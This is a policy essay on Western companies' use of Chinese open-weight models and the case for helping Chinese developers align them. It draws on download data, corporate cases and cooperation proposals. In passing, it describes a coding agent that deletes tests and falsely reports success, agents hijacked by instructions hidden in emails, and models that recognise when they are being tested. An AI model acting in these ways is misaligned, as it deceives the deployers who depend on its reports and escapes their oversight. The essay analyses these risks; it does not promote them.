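# Western Use of Chinese Open-Weight AI Models as a Reason to Help Align Them

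## How Chinese open-weight models reach products outside China

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese companies publish many of the most popular ones. Alibaba makes the Qwen family, which developers download more than any other. DeepSeek releases models under its own name, Moonshot AI releases the Kimi models, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, releases the GLM models. American firms, and probably many European ones, build products on these Chinese models.

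Some writers argue that if Western firms (those in the United States, Europe and their close allies) rely on Chinese models, Western countries have a selfish reason to help Chinese developers make those models safe. Others answer that the West should replace the models, or that the firms using them can handle safety themselves. All of these positions assume that Western use is large and matters. How far that is true depends on which models the firms use and what they use them for.

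### From a Chinese lab to a Western product

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the weights over an enormous quantity of text until the model predicts well. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines certain requests. Everything the model has learned is stored in the weights. A "7B" model has 7 billion weights, saved in a few files. At two bytes per weight, they take up 14 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card.

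The original developer, the company that trained and released the model, uploads these files to a public repository, usually the American platform Hugging Face. Engineers at another firm download them onto servers that the firm owns or rents. They can use the model as it is or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Training on, say, ten thousand past customer-service conversations with good answers shifts the weights towards producing similar answers. Another method, which takes less computing power, leaves the downloaded weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file called an adapter. Engineers who are short of memory can quantize the model, storing each weight with fewer bits. At four bits, the 14 gigabytes shrink to 3.5. The model they started from is called the base model, and the modified version is a derivative. The firm gives the derivative its own name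 and puts it into a product, becoming the deployer, the party that runs the model.

Licences rarely stop companies from using Chinese open-weight models in their products. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily article on the site of a Chinese trade-promotion body, cites Hugging Face's review of 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters. Of these, 59% carried the Apache 2.0 licence and 22% the MIT licence, both of which let a company modify a model and sell the result. None of the 178 was limited to non-commercial use. Terms may be tightening for large commercial users. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party write in a joint November 2026 report that new licences require some of these users to negotiate separate agreements.

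When a product uses a Chinese company's online service, every prompt goes to servers that the company controls. The company can store the text, block a user, fix a fault overnight or swap the model without notice. When a deployer downloads the weights instead, prompts stay wherever the deployer runs the model. Even the House committees, which are hostile to the practice, accept that hosting on American servers makes it much less likely that users' data will end up in China, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a wire story on the committees' report. But the developer can no longer repair the model directly. If DeepSeek discovers a flaw, it can publish a better version, but copies already installed in other people's products stay as they are until each deployer replaces them.

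A downloaded model keeps its trained behaviour, including what it refuses, which political topics it avoids, how carefully it writes code, and how it acts when nobody is checking. A deployer can test for these behaviours but usually cannot look up where they came from. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The state of open source AI* (2026) and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. This is why careful writers call such models "open-weight" and not "open-source". According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, when developers share neither data nor code, their decisions become the defaults for downstream users.

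Developers also make derivatives of derivatives, and the original model's nationality gets harder to see with each step. In the first seven months of 2026, most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations published were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to Hugging Face's summer report, as covered by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). These adaptations include fine-tuned models, but also quantized copies, changes of file format and versions tuned to run on a particular chip, and the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia published more new repositories than anyone else. Many of these "American" models are therefore repackaged Chinese weights that presumably behave much as they did when Alibaba or Moonshot released them.

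Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, makes it even harder to classify a model by country. DeepSeek, for example, trained a model based on Meta's Llama on answers from its own R1. Whether the result counts as Chinese or American depends on which of its properties one cares about.

### Alignment, safeguards and who gets hurt

"Safe" covers at least two things that people often confuse. Alignment is training that makes a model pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is observing it. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A developer can train them into the model, or a deployer can add them around it, for instance as a filter on incoming messages.

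If a firm asks a coding agent to make a failing program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests and reports success, the failure is one of alignment, because nobody made a harmful request for safeguards to block. A model that gives a criminal working ransomware on request lacks safeguards, even though it did exactly what its user intended. Developers often train both properties in the same stage, which is one reason people confuse them, but a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

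The deployer is the one harmed in the coding example, and also suffers most of the harm from agent hijacking. In this attack, instructions hidden in an email, web page or document make an AI agent act against its own user. An outsider starts the attack, but it works only because the victim chose to run a model that follows those instructions.

The House Homeland Security Committee describes breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The attacker deployed the model, so the banks would have been just as exposed if no company in South Korea had ever used a Chinese model.

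This distinction matters to the policy argument. Western firms' use of Qwen or Kimi gives the West a special stake in preventing harms to deployers. It does not add to the West's stake in preventing misuse, which exists as soon as the weights are public, regardless of who else downloads them. Loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot easily regain it, is an intermediate case. It would start in some deployer's system but spread beyond it, and Western use matters here only to the extent that Western firms give capable models real autonomy.

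### Counting downloads, derivatives and tokens

The most careful public count is *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked downloads of about 1,500 mainstream text-generating models on Hugging Face from November 2023. Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand argue for more American open models, so they have some interest in showing a gap, but they publish their method and its weaknesses. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Chinese models had passed American ones only the previous summer, so most of this lead built up in about eight months.

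Download counts are weak evidence of what people do with a model, so Lambert and Brand also counted new derivatives, which they identified by the tag uploaders use to name the base model. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. All Chinese models together accounted for 70% that month, so nearly all new derivatives of Chinese models were built on Qwen.

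The remaining measure is the number of tokens, or units of text, that models process. OpenRouter is a marketplace through which developers send requests to many different models, and its records are the nearest thing to a public measure of use. Among the ten most-used open models there each month, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to over 70% in the fourteen months to January 2026. OpenRouter supplied data only for those ten, so the figures exclude less-used open models and closed models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's best. Requests may go either to a Chinese developer's own servers or to Western companies hosting the weights, so the tokens mix the two kinds of use described earlier.

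More recent data support this. *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported 34.25 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 9.17 trillion for American ones in the week of 3 to 9 August, based on OpenRouter's ranking.

Published totals for Qwen differ by a factor of three or more. Hugging Face (2026) published a spring survey of its platform in March 2026 and further reports in August and November. CCPIT and Constellation Research reported the August numbers, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the November numbers in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). Alibaba gave its own figures in an August statement, which Rai (2026) reported for Bloomberg in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*.

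| Who counted | What and where | Period | Qwen total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | Downloads of mainstream text-generating models, Hugging Face only | Nov 2023 to March 2026 | 942 million |
| Hugging Face (via CCPIT) | Downloads of Qwen models, Hugging Face only | 2026, to about the end of July | 2.045 billion |
| Alibaba (via Rai and CCPIT) | Downloads on all platforms | Disputed | Over 3 billion |
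| Hugging Face | Derivatives, narrow count | To March 2026 | Over 113,000 |
| Hugging Face | All models that carry a Qwen tag | To March 2026 | Over 200,000 |
| Hugging Face (via Constellation Research) | Derivatives | To about the end of July 2026 | 151,448 |
| Hugging Face (via 凤凰网) | Derivatives | To November 2026 | Over 170,000 |
| Alibaba (via Rai) | Derivatives | To August 2026 | Over 300,000 |

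The download counts differ partly because they cover different things. Lambert and Brand leave out embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search engines and attract huge automated traffic, and they filtered suspicious spikes out of their older data. They measured 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February 2026. Seven months at that rate would total about 1.1 billion, so the other 900 million or so in Hugging Face's figure must come from faster growth and wider coverage. Alibaba also counts downloads from other platforms, such as ModelScope, Hugging Face's Chinese counterpart.

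The period covered by Alibaba's figure of 3 billion downloads is unclear. Rai reports that the downloads accumulated "in the past six months", while CCPIT reports a cumulative total. Hugging Face's figure of 2 billion in seven months is compatible with either reading, so I would not rely on the 3 billion figure.

Counts of derivatives differ because people define a derivative differently. A quantized copy of Qwen, for example, is a new repository but hardly a new model. Lambert and Brand exclude the most common kinds of repackaged copy and anything with five or fewer downloads. Hugging Face's own figures are at least consistent with each other. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's report as finding 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day, which over four months brings a count of 151,448 to a little over 170,000.

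Estimates of China's share of downloads vary for similar reasons. Lambert and Brand put it at about 56%, and Hugging Face at 41% for the year to March 2026. A separate study of popular new models in 2025, reported in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, put it at 44%, against 28% for the United States. These figures probably understate how widely Chinese-trained models circulate. Models from individuals and loose groups with no clear home country make up about half of Hugging Face's all-time downloads. Constellation Research notes that one community account, Unsloth, the third-largest source of derivatives, largely repackages other people's models, many of them Qwen's.

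None of these figures measures the number of users. Lambert and Brand define a download as any request for a model's files, so automated software tests that repeatedly fetch the same small model inflate the count. Downloads can also understate use, because a bank or an airline can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and serve a million customers. Cloud companies keep their own copies too. Lambert and Brand reply that every usage measure they have found correlates strongly with downloads and shows the same trend. That is good evidence for the direction of the trend and the ranking, but weaker evidence for the scale of use, and it is no evidence of where the users are. Their regions are based on the developer's headquarters, so a download of Qwen counts as Chinese even if it comes from Chicago.

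### Most downloads are of small models

Lambert and Brand find that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about 75% of the downloads they track, and models with 7 to 9 billion make up a third of all downloads. The skew toward small models is greater when embedding models and other small tools are included. 华尔街见闻 reports from Hugging Face's summer data that, among models of known size, those under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and those above 100 billion for 1%.

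Qwen's lead in downloads depends on small models. It accounts for 44% of downloads of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all models from Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. DeepSeek leads among models with more than 250 billion parameters, with 47% of downloads.

Among large models the American position is better than the totals suggest. Lambert and Brand compare like with like by dividing a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age:

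$$\mathrm{RAM}(m,t)=\frac{D(m,t)}{C_{10}(b,t)}$$

Here $D(m,t)$ is the number of downloads of model $m$ after $t$ days, and $C_{10}(b,t)$ is the figure for the tenth-ranked model in size class $b$. A score above 1 means a model has more downloads than the tenth-ranked model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 17 after a week. Among the Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 never reached 1, but Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 20 after a month before falling to 7.

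The scores measure a model's popularity relative to its size. Lambert and Brand found that the best Chinese open models were more capable than the best American ones from late 2024 until January 2026, when their data end.

Western dependence extends beyond small models. Small models dominate downloads, partly because they are easy to download and test, but large models have handled a large share of tokens. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, each with several hundred billion parameters, handled up to 75.6% of the open-model tokens in OpenRouter's data in June 2025. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, with 309 billion parameters, went from nothing to 27.2% within weeks of its release. There seem to be two populations: many small models, mostly Qwen, that people download, modify and build into other software, and a few very large ones that do a great deal of work on rented servers. A large model acting as a coding agent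 has much more scope for alarming behavior than a small classifier that sorts support tickets, and there are far fewer large models to worry about.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

The best-documented corporate users are three American companies that the two House committees began investigating in April 2026. Much of the information comes from the companies themselves, which all handed over documents and briefed committee staff. But it was published in a report by two committee chairmen who chose the cases and want Chinese models out of federal contract work. The report calls the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post on the report's first twenty pages. None of the companies immediately responded to a request for comment for Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*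 (2026).

The clearest example is Airbnb, which runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. Prokerala reports that one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had already said in October 2025 that the company preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for its customer-service chatbot because it was "fast and cheap", according to The Wire China (2025). The Lowy Institute lists Qwen as one of 13 AI models in Airbnb's system.

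DoorDash, the food-delivery company, reported wider but shallower use. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way. The threshold for "non-trivial" was $5,000 in computing and serving costs, which is very little for a company of that size, so the 25 families are evidence of broad use but not of heavy use. Replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but DoorDash told the committees that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Fortune (2026) reported that its chief technology officer, Andy Fang, has described delegating "lower-level work" in coding to Kimi.

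Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one. This is normal for open weights, so nobody can find such use from invoices.

Composer 2, the flagship model inside Anysphere's popular programming tool Cursor, is the closest case to the worry about renamed models. Anysphere built it on Moonshot AI's Kimi and sold it under its own name, so early users could not tell from the label where it came from. The origin became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Anysphere's technical report now names the base model, and Fortune reports that the company has acknowledged building on Kimi.

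Other examples come from executives' remarks. Fortune cites a June 2026 post in which Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said the company had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya gave a similar account of Kimi K2 in 2025, according to The Wire China. Such remarks don't show whether a company runs the models itself or buys access from a host.

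Low prices are a clear motive for using Chinese models. Fortune lists a price of $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Fable model, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and about $0.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For some work the cheaper models are nearly as good. According to 凤凰网's account of Hugging Face's autumn report, GLM-5.3 solved 69% of the tasks in a software-engineering test at an average of $3.99 per task, while Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. The gap is still wide on scientific work, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scoring 13% on a test where GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

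### Europe, and the caution of large firms

There is much less evidence about Europe. The House committees questioned American companies, and the download counts do not separate out European users. Lambert and Brand's figures do show that the share of new derivatives built on European models fell from 58% in January 2024, when the French company Mistral dominated, to 4% in February 2026. European developers who fine-tune open models can choose from the same models as American developers, with the same permissive licences and prices, so they have probably moved to Qwen as well.

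But this is an inference, and Hugging Face notes that models tend to be used most in the region that produced them. European governments are also paying for alternatives. Hugging Face points to several EU-funded projects, and Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released its weights, data and training code. I think substantial European use is likely, but its size is unknown.

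Large companies seem to be more careful about Chinese models than the download charts suggest. More than 30% of the Fortune 500 have verified accounts on Hugging Face, but that is a sign of interest in open models in general. According to the same spring survey, Western organisations are increasingly looking for commercially usable alternatives to Chinese models. The firms the committees examined fit this pattern. Airbnb keeps its Qwen models on American infrastructure and uses them alongside others. DoorDash has an approval process and could quickly stop using most of its Chinese models.

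Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, is less charitable. Smalley quotes him as expecting companies to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". The known cases don't fit either description perfectly. The firms took care over where their data go, a risk that downloading the weights mostly removes. Public accounts are much less clear about how closely the firms examined the models' behaviour, which comes with the downloaded weights.

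American developers have begun to offer these cautious buyers alternatives to Chinese models. 凤凰网 reports that by late November 2026, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million downloads and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B had 1.25 million, both within about four months of release. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a model of similar size that also came out in August, gained likes on Hugging Face faster than any earlier model.

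## The case for helping Chinese developers align their models

When Airbnb's assistant answers a guest, the words come from a version of Qwen, so a flaw that Alibaba left in Qwen can become Airbnb's problem. The selfish case for helping Alibaba starts there. Five premises lead from that fact to the conclusion that Western governments, companies or researchers should help Chinese developers with alignment:

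1. Western firms run Chinese open-weight models on a scale, or for purposes, that matter.
2. Defects in the original model reach those firms' products, even after the firms have modified it.
3. The original developer can fix some of these defects more cheaply or more thoroughly than thousands of separate deployers can.
4. Outside help would change what the developer releases.
5. The help costs the helper less than the helper gains.

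If any of these five claims is false, the selfish argument fails, though there may be other reasons to help. Writers who favour cooperation with China each defend one or two of them, usually to support a different conclusion.

### Who defends which premise

Few people dispute that American firms run Chinese open-weight models. Andrew Lohn (2026) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in *Andrew Lohn Testimony* that even major US companies use them, because they can run them on their own servers and keep sensitive data away from OpenAI. He worries that cheap Chinese models undercut American AI services and reduce American leverage. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* cites their use by Airbnb and Perplexity, an AI search company, to argue that a ban would be costly. The same fact can therefore support competing with China, leaving the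 models alone, or helping to fix them.

The claim that a model's defects carry over to products built on its weights has weaker support. In their Foreign Affairs essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Christina Knight and Scott Singer (2026) cite US government tests in which a DeepSeek model followed malicious instructions much more often than leading American models. They add that the risk grows when a Chinese model powers many autonomous agents, for example through OpenClaw, a popular program that lets a model browse the web and use databases without supervision. But the tests covered the model as released, and Knight and Singer do not discuss whether the weakness persists after a firm fine-tunes it.

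In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out that users can modify a downloaded model without the developer's knowledge, which makes it hard to keep the developer's protections in place. This could weaken the case for helping Chinese developers, since a repair by Alibaba could be lost in the same way. But people who worry about this mostly have in mind criminals who remove refusals on purpose. Airbnb has no reason to do that and would lose a protection only by accident, as a side effect of fine-tuning. Experiments can measure how often that happens.

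There is better evidence that some repairs should be made by the original developer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes careful filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a model after release. This research agenda had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic. A model that was never trained on instructions for weaponising a pathogen can't be tricked into repeating them, and anyone who wants it to have that knowledge has to add it. Only the original developer can filter the data, because everyone else receives the weights after training.

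However, the filters that Bengio and colleagues discuss remove weapons-relevant material and child sexual abuse material. They address misuse risks, which Western use does not increase. Filtering probably does much less to prevent failures that hurt deployers, such as a coding agent faking its test results, because no particular set of documents teaches that behaviour. For those failures, the premise depends on economies of scale. Alibaba can retrain once and everyone who builds on the next Qwen benefits, while deployers who repair their own copies must each do the work separately. This is plausible, but none of these writers has tried to estimate the saving.

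Nobody has properly defended the premise that outside help would change what Chinese companies release. Knight and Singer come closest, with an example from gene editing. In 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, revealed that he had secretly altered the genes of twin babies in the hope of protecting them from HIV. International bodies urged China to develop bioethical standards, and a bipartisan group of US senators introduced a resolution promoting cooperation. China then outlawed unauthorised editing of the human germline and set up a national ethics committee. Many of its rules now match those of Europe and North America, at least on paper.

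That is evidence that Beijing can adopt foreign standards after a scandal, but it is weak evidence that Alibaba would train Qwen differently if someone sent it a better procedure. No one had to teach Chinese biologists a method, and the government had its own reasons to act.

Western use also plays little part in these writers' own reasoning. Knight and Singer worry that one person could use a model to cause a disaster from Dalian, Dallas or Delhi. MacCarthy and Schonander made a similar case earlier in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), arguing that a cyberattack on Chinese manufacturing could hurt the world economy, and that Chinese open models refuse requests to make bioweapons less reliably than American ones. These concerns would remain even if Western companies such as Airbnb switched to American models. The argument from Western use is therefore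 an addition to the published case for cooperation, and it needs to supply a reason that the others lack.

### What "help" could mean

Publication is the easiest form of help. When a laboratory puts a training method, its code or a suite of tests online, engineers at Alibaba can use it without any coordination between the two. Much of this already happens. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Any estimate of a new programme's benefit should therefore count only what it adds to this existing exchange.

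Experts can also exchange information in person or through their governments. The U.S. and Chinese governments held AI talks in September 2026, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. MacCarthy and Schonander want regular exchanges on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons, and failures of reliability. These exchanges would cover test protocols, red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), alignment methods, and techniques that confine a model to a safe environment. Of the three risks, reliability matters most to a Western deployer. MacCarthy and Schonander mention defective code and mistaken recommendations, though they have in mind failures bad enough to damage critical infrastructure.

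Joint testing involves closer contact. Bucknall and colleagues cite a joint testing exercise run by the American and British AI safety institutes. Such an exercise requires special access from the developer if the model is closed, but both teams can download the same files for Qwen or DeepSeek.

Direct technical assistance would go further. American researchers might work with Alibaba's engineers to clean the training data, or to fix a training task that rewards a coding agent for deleting the tests it was supposed to pass. This is the most natural reading of "help them align their models", but none of these writers proposes it.

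The nearest proposal, in Goldstein and Salib's *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), is more radical and has a different purpose. It calls for a joint US-China laboratory with one American and one Chinese chief executive. The two countries would have equal control and equal shares of the tax revenue from its profits. Goldstein and Salib argue that a race is least attractive when the two countries are close, because each then has a serious chance of losing, and losing could mean permanent domination. A joint lab at the frontier would give both countries the most powerful systems at about the same time. It would deliberately share capabilities, which most advocates of safety cooperation are trying to avoid.

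All of these forms of help are limited because the helper may not know how to align the models. MacCarthy and Schonander call the alignment of open models an unsolved technical problem. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, writes that leading scientists in both countries do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. American researchers can still share partial methods and better tests, and they may learn something in return, since Sheehan expects some future breakthroughs may come from China.

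### Where Knight and Singer draw the line

Knight and Singer argue that the two countries should share methods of looking for dangers but keep the details of what they find to themselves.

For testing, this means discussing how to organise red teams, how to use language models in place of human attackers, and how to probe a model built into an application that writes code or browses the web. It also covers laboratory studies in which people with varying expertise, some with a model's help, try to make a harmless stand-in for a dangerous compound. The two sides could compare security rules and choices of stand-in, but they would not reveal the exact prompts that make a model misbehave or the biological knowledge that makes it dangerous. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, repeats these limits and suggests that the US government work with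 the leading AI companies to avoid accidentally giving away intellectual property.

Knight and Singer allow discussion of external safeguards, such as content filters, limits on what an agent may execute, and usage restrictions. They rule out discussion of methods that require access to a model's inner workings, because these could reveal how a company builds its models and help a rival build better ones.

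This line is sensible for protecting American secrets, but it works poorly for open-weight models. A content filter is a separate program that checks a model's inputs and outputs. If DeepSeek runs a better filter on its own servers, the filter protects customers of DeepSeek's online service. A firm in Chicago that has downloaded the weights gets no filter unless DeepSeek also publishes it and the firm installs it. The firm does inherit the model's trained behaviour, but most methods for changing that behaviour seem to fall on the forbidden side of the line, since explaining them means explaining how a model is built.

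That leaves test procedures as the part of the proposal that could reach Western deployers, though only indirectly. Suppose American experts show a Chinese lab how to test whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in emails. To help Western deployers, the lab must then run the test, find that its model obeys them, decide to fix the problem, work out how, retrain the model, and release a better version, which deployers must adopt. The Americans contribute only the test procedure. Knight and Singer accept that the rest depends on China, which they say must invest in its own technical capacity before cooperation is much use.

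The secrecy problem may be smaller than their rule implies. The inner workings of an open-weight model are already public, so an American researcher could study Qwen's weights and publish a repair without disclosing anything about how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its own models. The repair might still make Qwen a stronger competitor, which is a separate concern from leaking trade secrets.

### Checking the result without trust

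Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China in June 2026, argue that openness also removes an obstacle that causes many agreements between rivals to fail. Researchers anywhere can download an open-weight model, inspect it and test whether it meets a standard, without taking the developer's word or building special inspection facilities.

Loke and Casper also argue that the two governments' interests overlap more than people assume. Both want a thriving supply of open models, and an accident with one could turn the public against all of them. Chinese regulators have urged open-model developers to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a government-affiliated Chinese think tank has tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. Loke and Casper propose a bilateral technical working group, advised by leading developers, that would meet regularly and might eventually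 produce shared standards for high-risk open models.

Open weights make the selfish argument easier to test. If an American institute helps Alibaba make its models more resistant to agent hijacking, it can compare the next Qwen with the last one and stop if nothing has changed. The comparison would not prove that the help caused any improvement, but it would expose a programme that achieves nothing. The institute could not run this check on a closed Chinese model that the public can only reach through a website.

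The check works better for some properties than for others. Testing whether a model refuses a dangerous request is fairly simple, but alignment is harder to test because it includes how a model behaves when it believes nobody is watching. Bengio and colleagues list models' ability to tell when they are being tested as a major obstacle to safety evaluation. The weights help because researchers can examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers, but researchers cannot yet read a model's intentions from its parameters. Open weights also come without the training data, so outsiders cannot easily confirm that a developer filtered it as promised.

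Loke and Casper do not claim that help would make Chinese developers release better models, and they warn that both sides may be tempted to use safety standards against each other. If every Chinese model failed an American standard, Beijing would see the standard as trade policy, even if that was not the intent. MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to use safety talks to press China to abandon open release, because Beijing would see that as an indirect attempt to hold back its AI industry.

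### What the help might cost

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the boldest claim about how little sharing alignment work would reduce a country's lead. It proposes that states publish their alignment methods, including code, training procedures, benchmarks and red-teaming results, while keeping their capability research private. If the United States discovered a better way to detect deceptive outputs and classified it, its rivals would keep building less safe systems, and the chance that one of them loses control would not change. If it published the method, everyone would be safer and America would keep its lead, because alignment methods "don't help you train bigger models". The post describes this as giving up one second of lead time to gain ten minutes on the doomsday clock.

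The post concedes that some methods improve both alignment and capability. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. RLHF made chatbots better behaved and more useful. For such methods, the post suggests leaving out the details that matter for capability and, where that is impossible, accepting a small loss.

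Its further claim that alignment methods do not help anyone build better products cannot be right for the cases that matter to Western deployers. A coding agent that stops faking test results is a better product, and customers would pay for it. Bengio and colleagues call concerns about the reliability and security of agents a leading bottleneck to adoption, so making agents more reliable and secure helps business as well as safety.

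The selfish argument depends on two premises, that help would change what Chinese developers release and that it would cost little commercially. Each is plausible, but they are most plausible for different kinds of help. Alibaba would most gladly adopt repairs that make Qwen more useful, but those repairs would also do the most to help Qwen take customers from American companies. Sharing a method that guards only against loss of control would give away almost nothing commercially, but for the same reason Alibaba has little commercial motive to spend money on it.

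RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the fullest account of the downsides, describing three ways safety work can spill over beyond safety. Some methods directly serve any purpose. RLHF, for example, can train a model to follow Communist Party ideology as easily as liberal values. Other methods can be repurposed, as when a developer uses a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack better. And some research produces insights that later make models more efficient, as has happened a few times with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

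RAND also worries that making China's AI safer might encourage it to move faster, for instance by putting AI that is safer but still unreliable into military systems. American officials once declined to share permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, with Pakistan because they feared that greater control would lead it to keep its weapons at higher readiness. RAND concludes that cooperation on non-technical matters, such as incident reporting and risk management, is safer.

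How much this weighs against helping with Qwen depends on the method. The military worry barely applies to a fix that stops a customer-service agent from obeying instructions in strangers' emails. The worry about lost advantage is more serious. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would eventually discover most of the same things, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a few months would be a large part of the gap.

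Sheehan suggests that if a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. Nobody can measure safety in those units, so this is a rule of thumb, but it shifts the question from whether safety research in general is dual-use to how much more a particular method improves safety than capability. By this standard, publishing a test for agent hijacking would probably be acceptable, while publishing a complete training recipe for reliable coding agents probably would not.

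Sheehan and Singer both reject loosening export controls on chips in exchange for safety work. Sheehan argues that making advanced AI safe takes sustained effort, and that a company or government that does it half-heartedly, as a concession, will do it badly. If that is right, helping Chinese developers align their models will work only if they already want aligned models.

### Four areas of cooperation and their risks

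Bucknall and colleagues examine costs of this kind area by area. They ask whether cooperation in an area could:

- advance dangerous capabilities everywhere
- advance the rival's capabilities in particular
- expose sensitive information
- give a malicious partner an opportunity to do harm

They apply these questions to four areas. Verification mechanisms are procedures for confirming claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a training run used. Protocols are written rules and best practices, including companies' safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents. Infrastructure means shared tools and computers for safety research. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. The table summarizes their assessment.

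| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Advances the rival's in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Unlikely in most cases | Mostly avoidable | Possible, such as details of chips or data centres | A partner could hide a backdoor that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Little, if negotiators avoid sensitive topics | None directly, but states may bend standards to their advantage |
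| Infrastructure | Possible, though the added effect may be small | Possible, but hard to hide on a shared system | Possible for some kinds | Misuse of shared computers, or tampering |
| Evaluations | Only indirectly, as developers chase higher scores | Yes, if partners share ways to draw out a model's peak performance | Yes for hacking or weapons tests, no for tests of bias | Small for shared benchmarks, larger for joint testing |

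They judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than the other two, but they do not say that rivals should avoid those two. They base this on reasoning and examples and do not try to measure the risks. They also say that they do not investigate the benefits of cooperation in each area, and the selfish argument depends on those benefits as much as on the risks.

The less risky areas of cooperation also seem less likely to improve Chinese models. A verification tool can confirm what Alibaba says about Qwen without improving Qwen. A protocol is safe to share because it records what both sides already know. Evaluations are the most likely of the four areas to lead to a better model, because a developer that can measure a defect can train against it, but they are also among the riskier areas. None of the four areas includes teaching a Chinese company how to align its models.

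Scott Singer co-wrote both this paper and the Foreign Affairs essay. The essay's distinction between test procedures and specific tactics can be read as a way to get some of the benefit of evaluations without the worst risk, since people can discuss how to run a red team without sharing the prompts that unlock a model's best performance.

The nuclear precedent supports the same conclusion. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without compromising weapons secrets. Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of such transfers, summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), found that more complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust.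 A test suite is more like the early locks, because anyone can run it once it is written. Training a large model to behave well under pressure is closer to the complex technologies, because it depends on data, computing power and much unwritten know-how. But Chinese labs have highly skilled engineers, so they should be better at using a published method than the analogy suggests.

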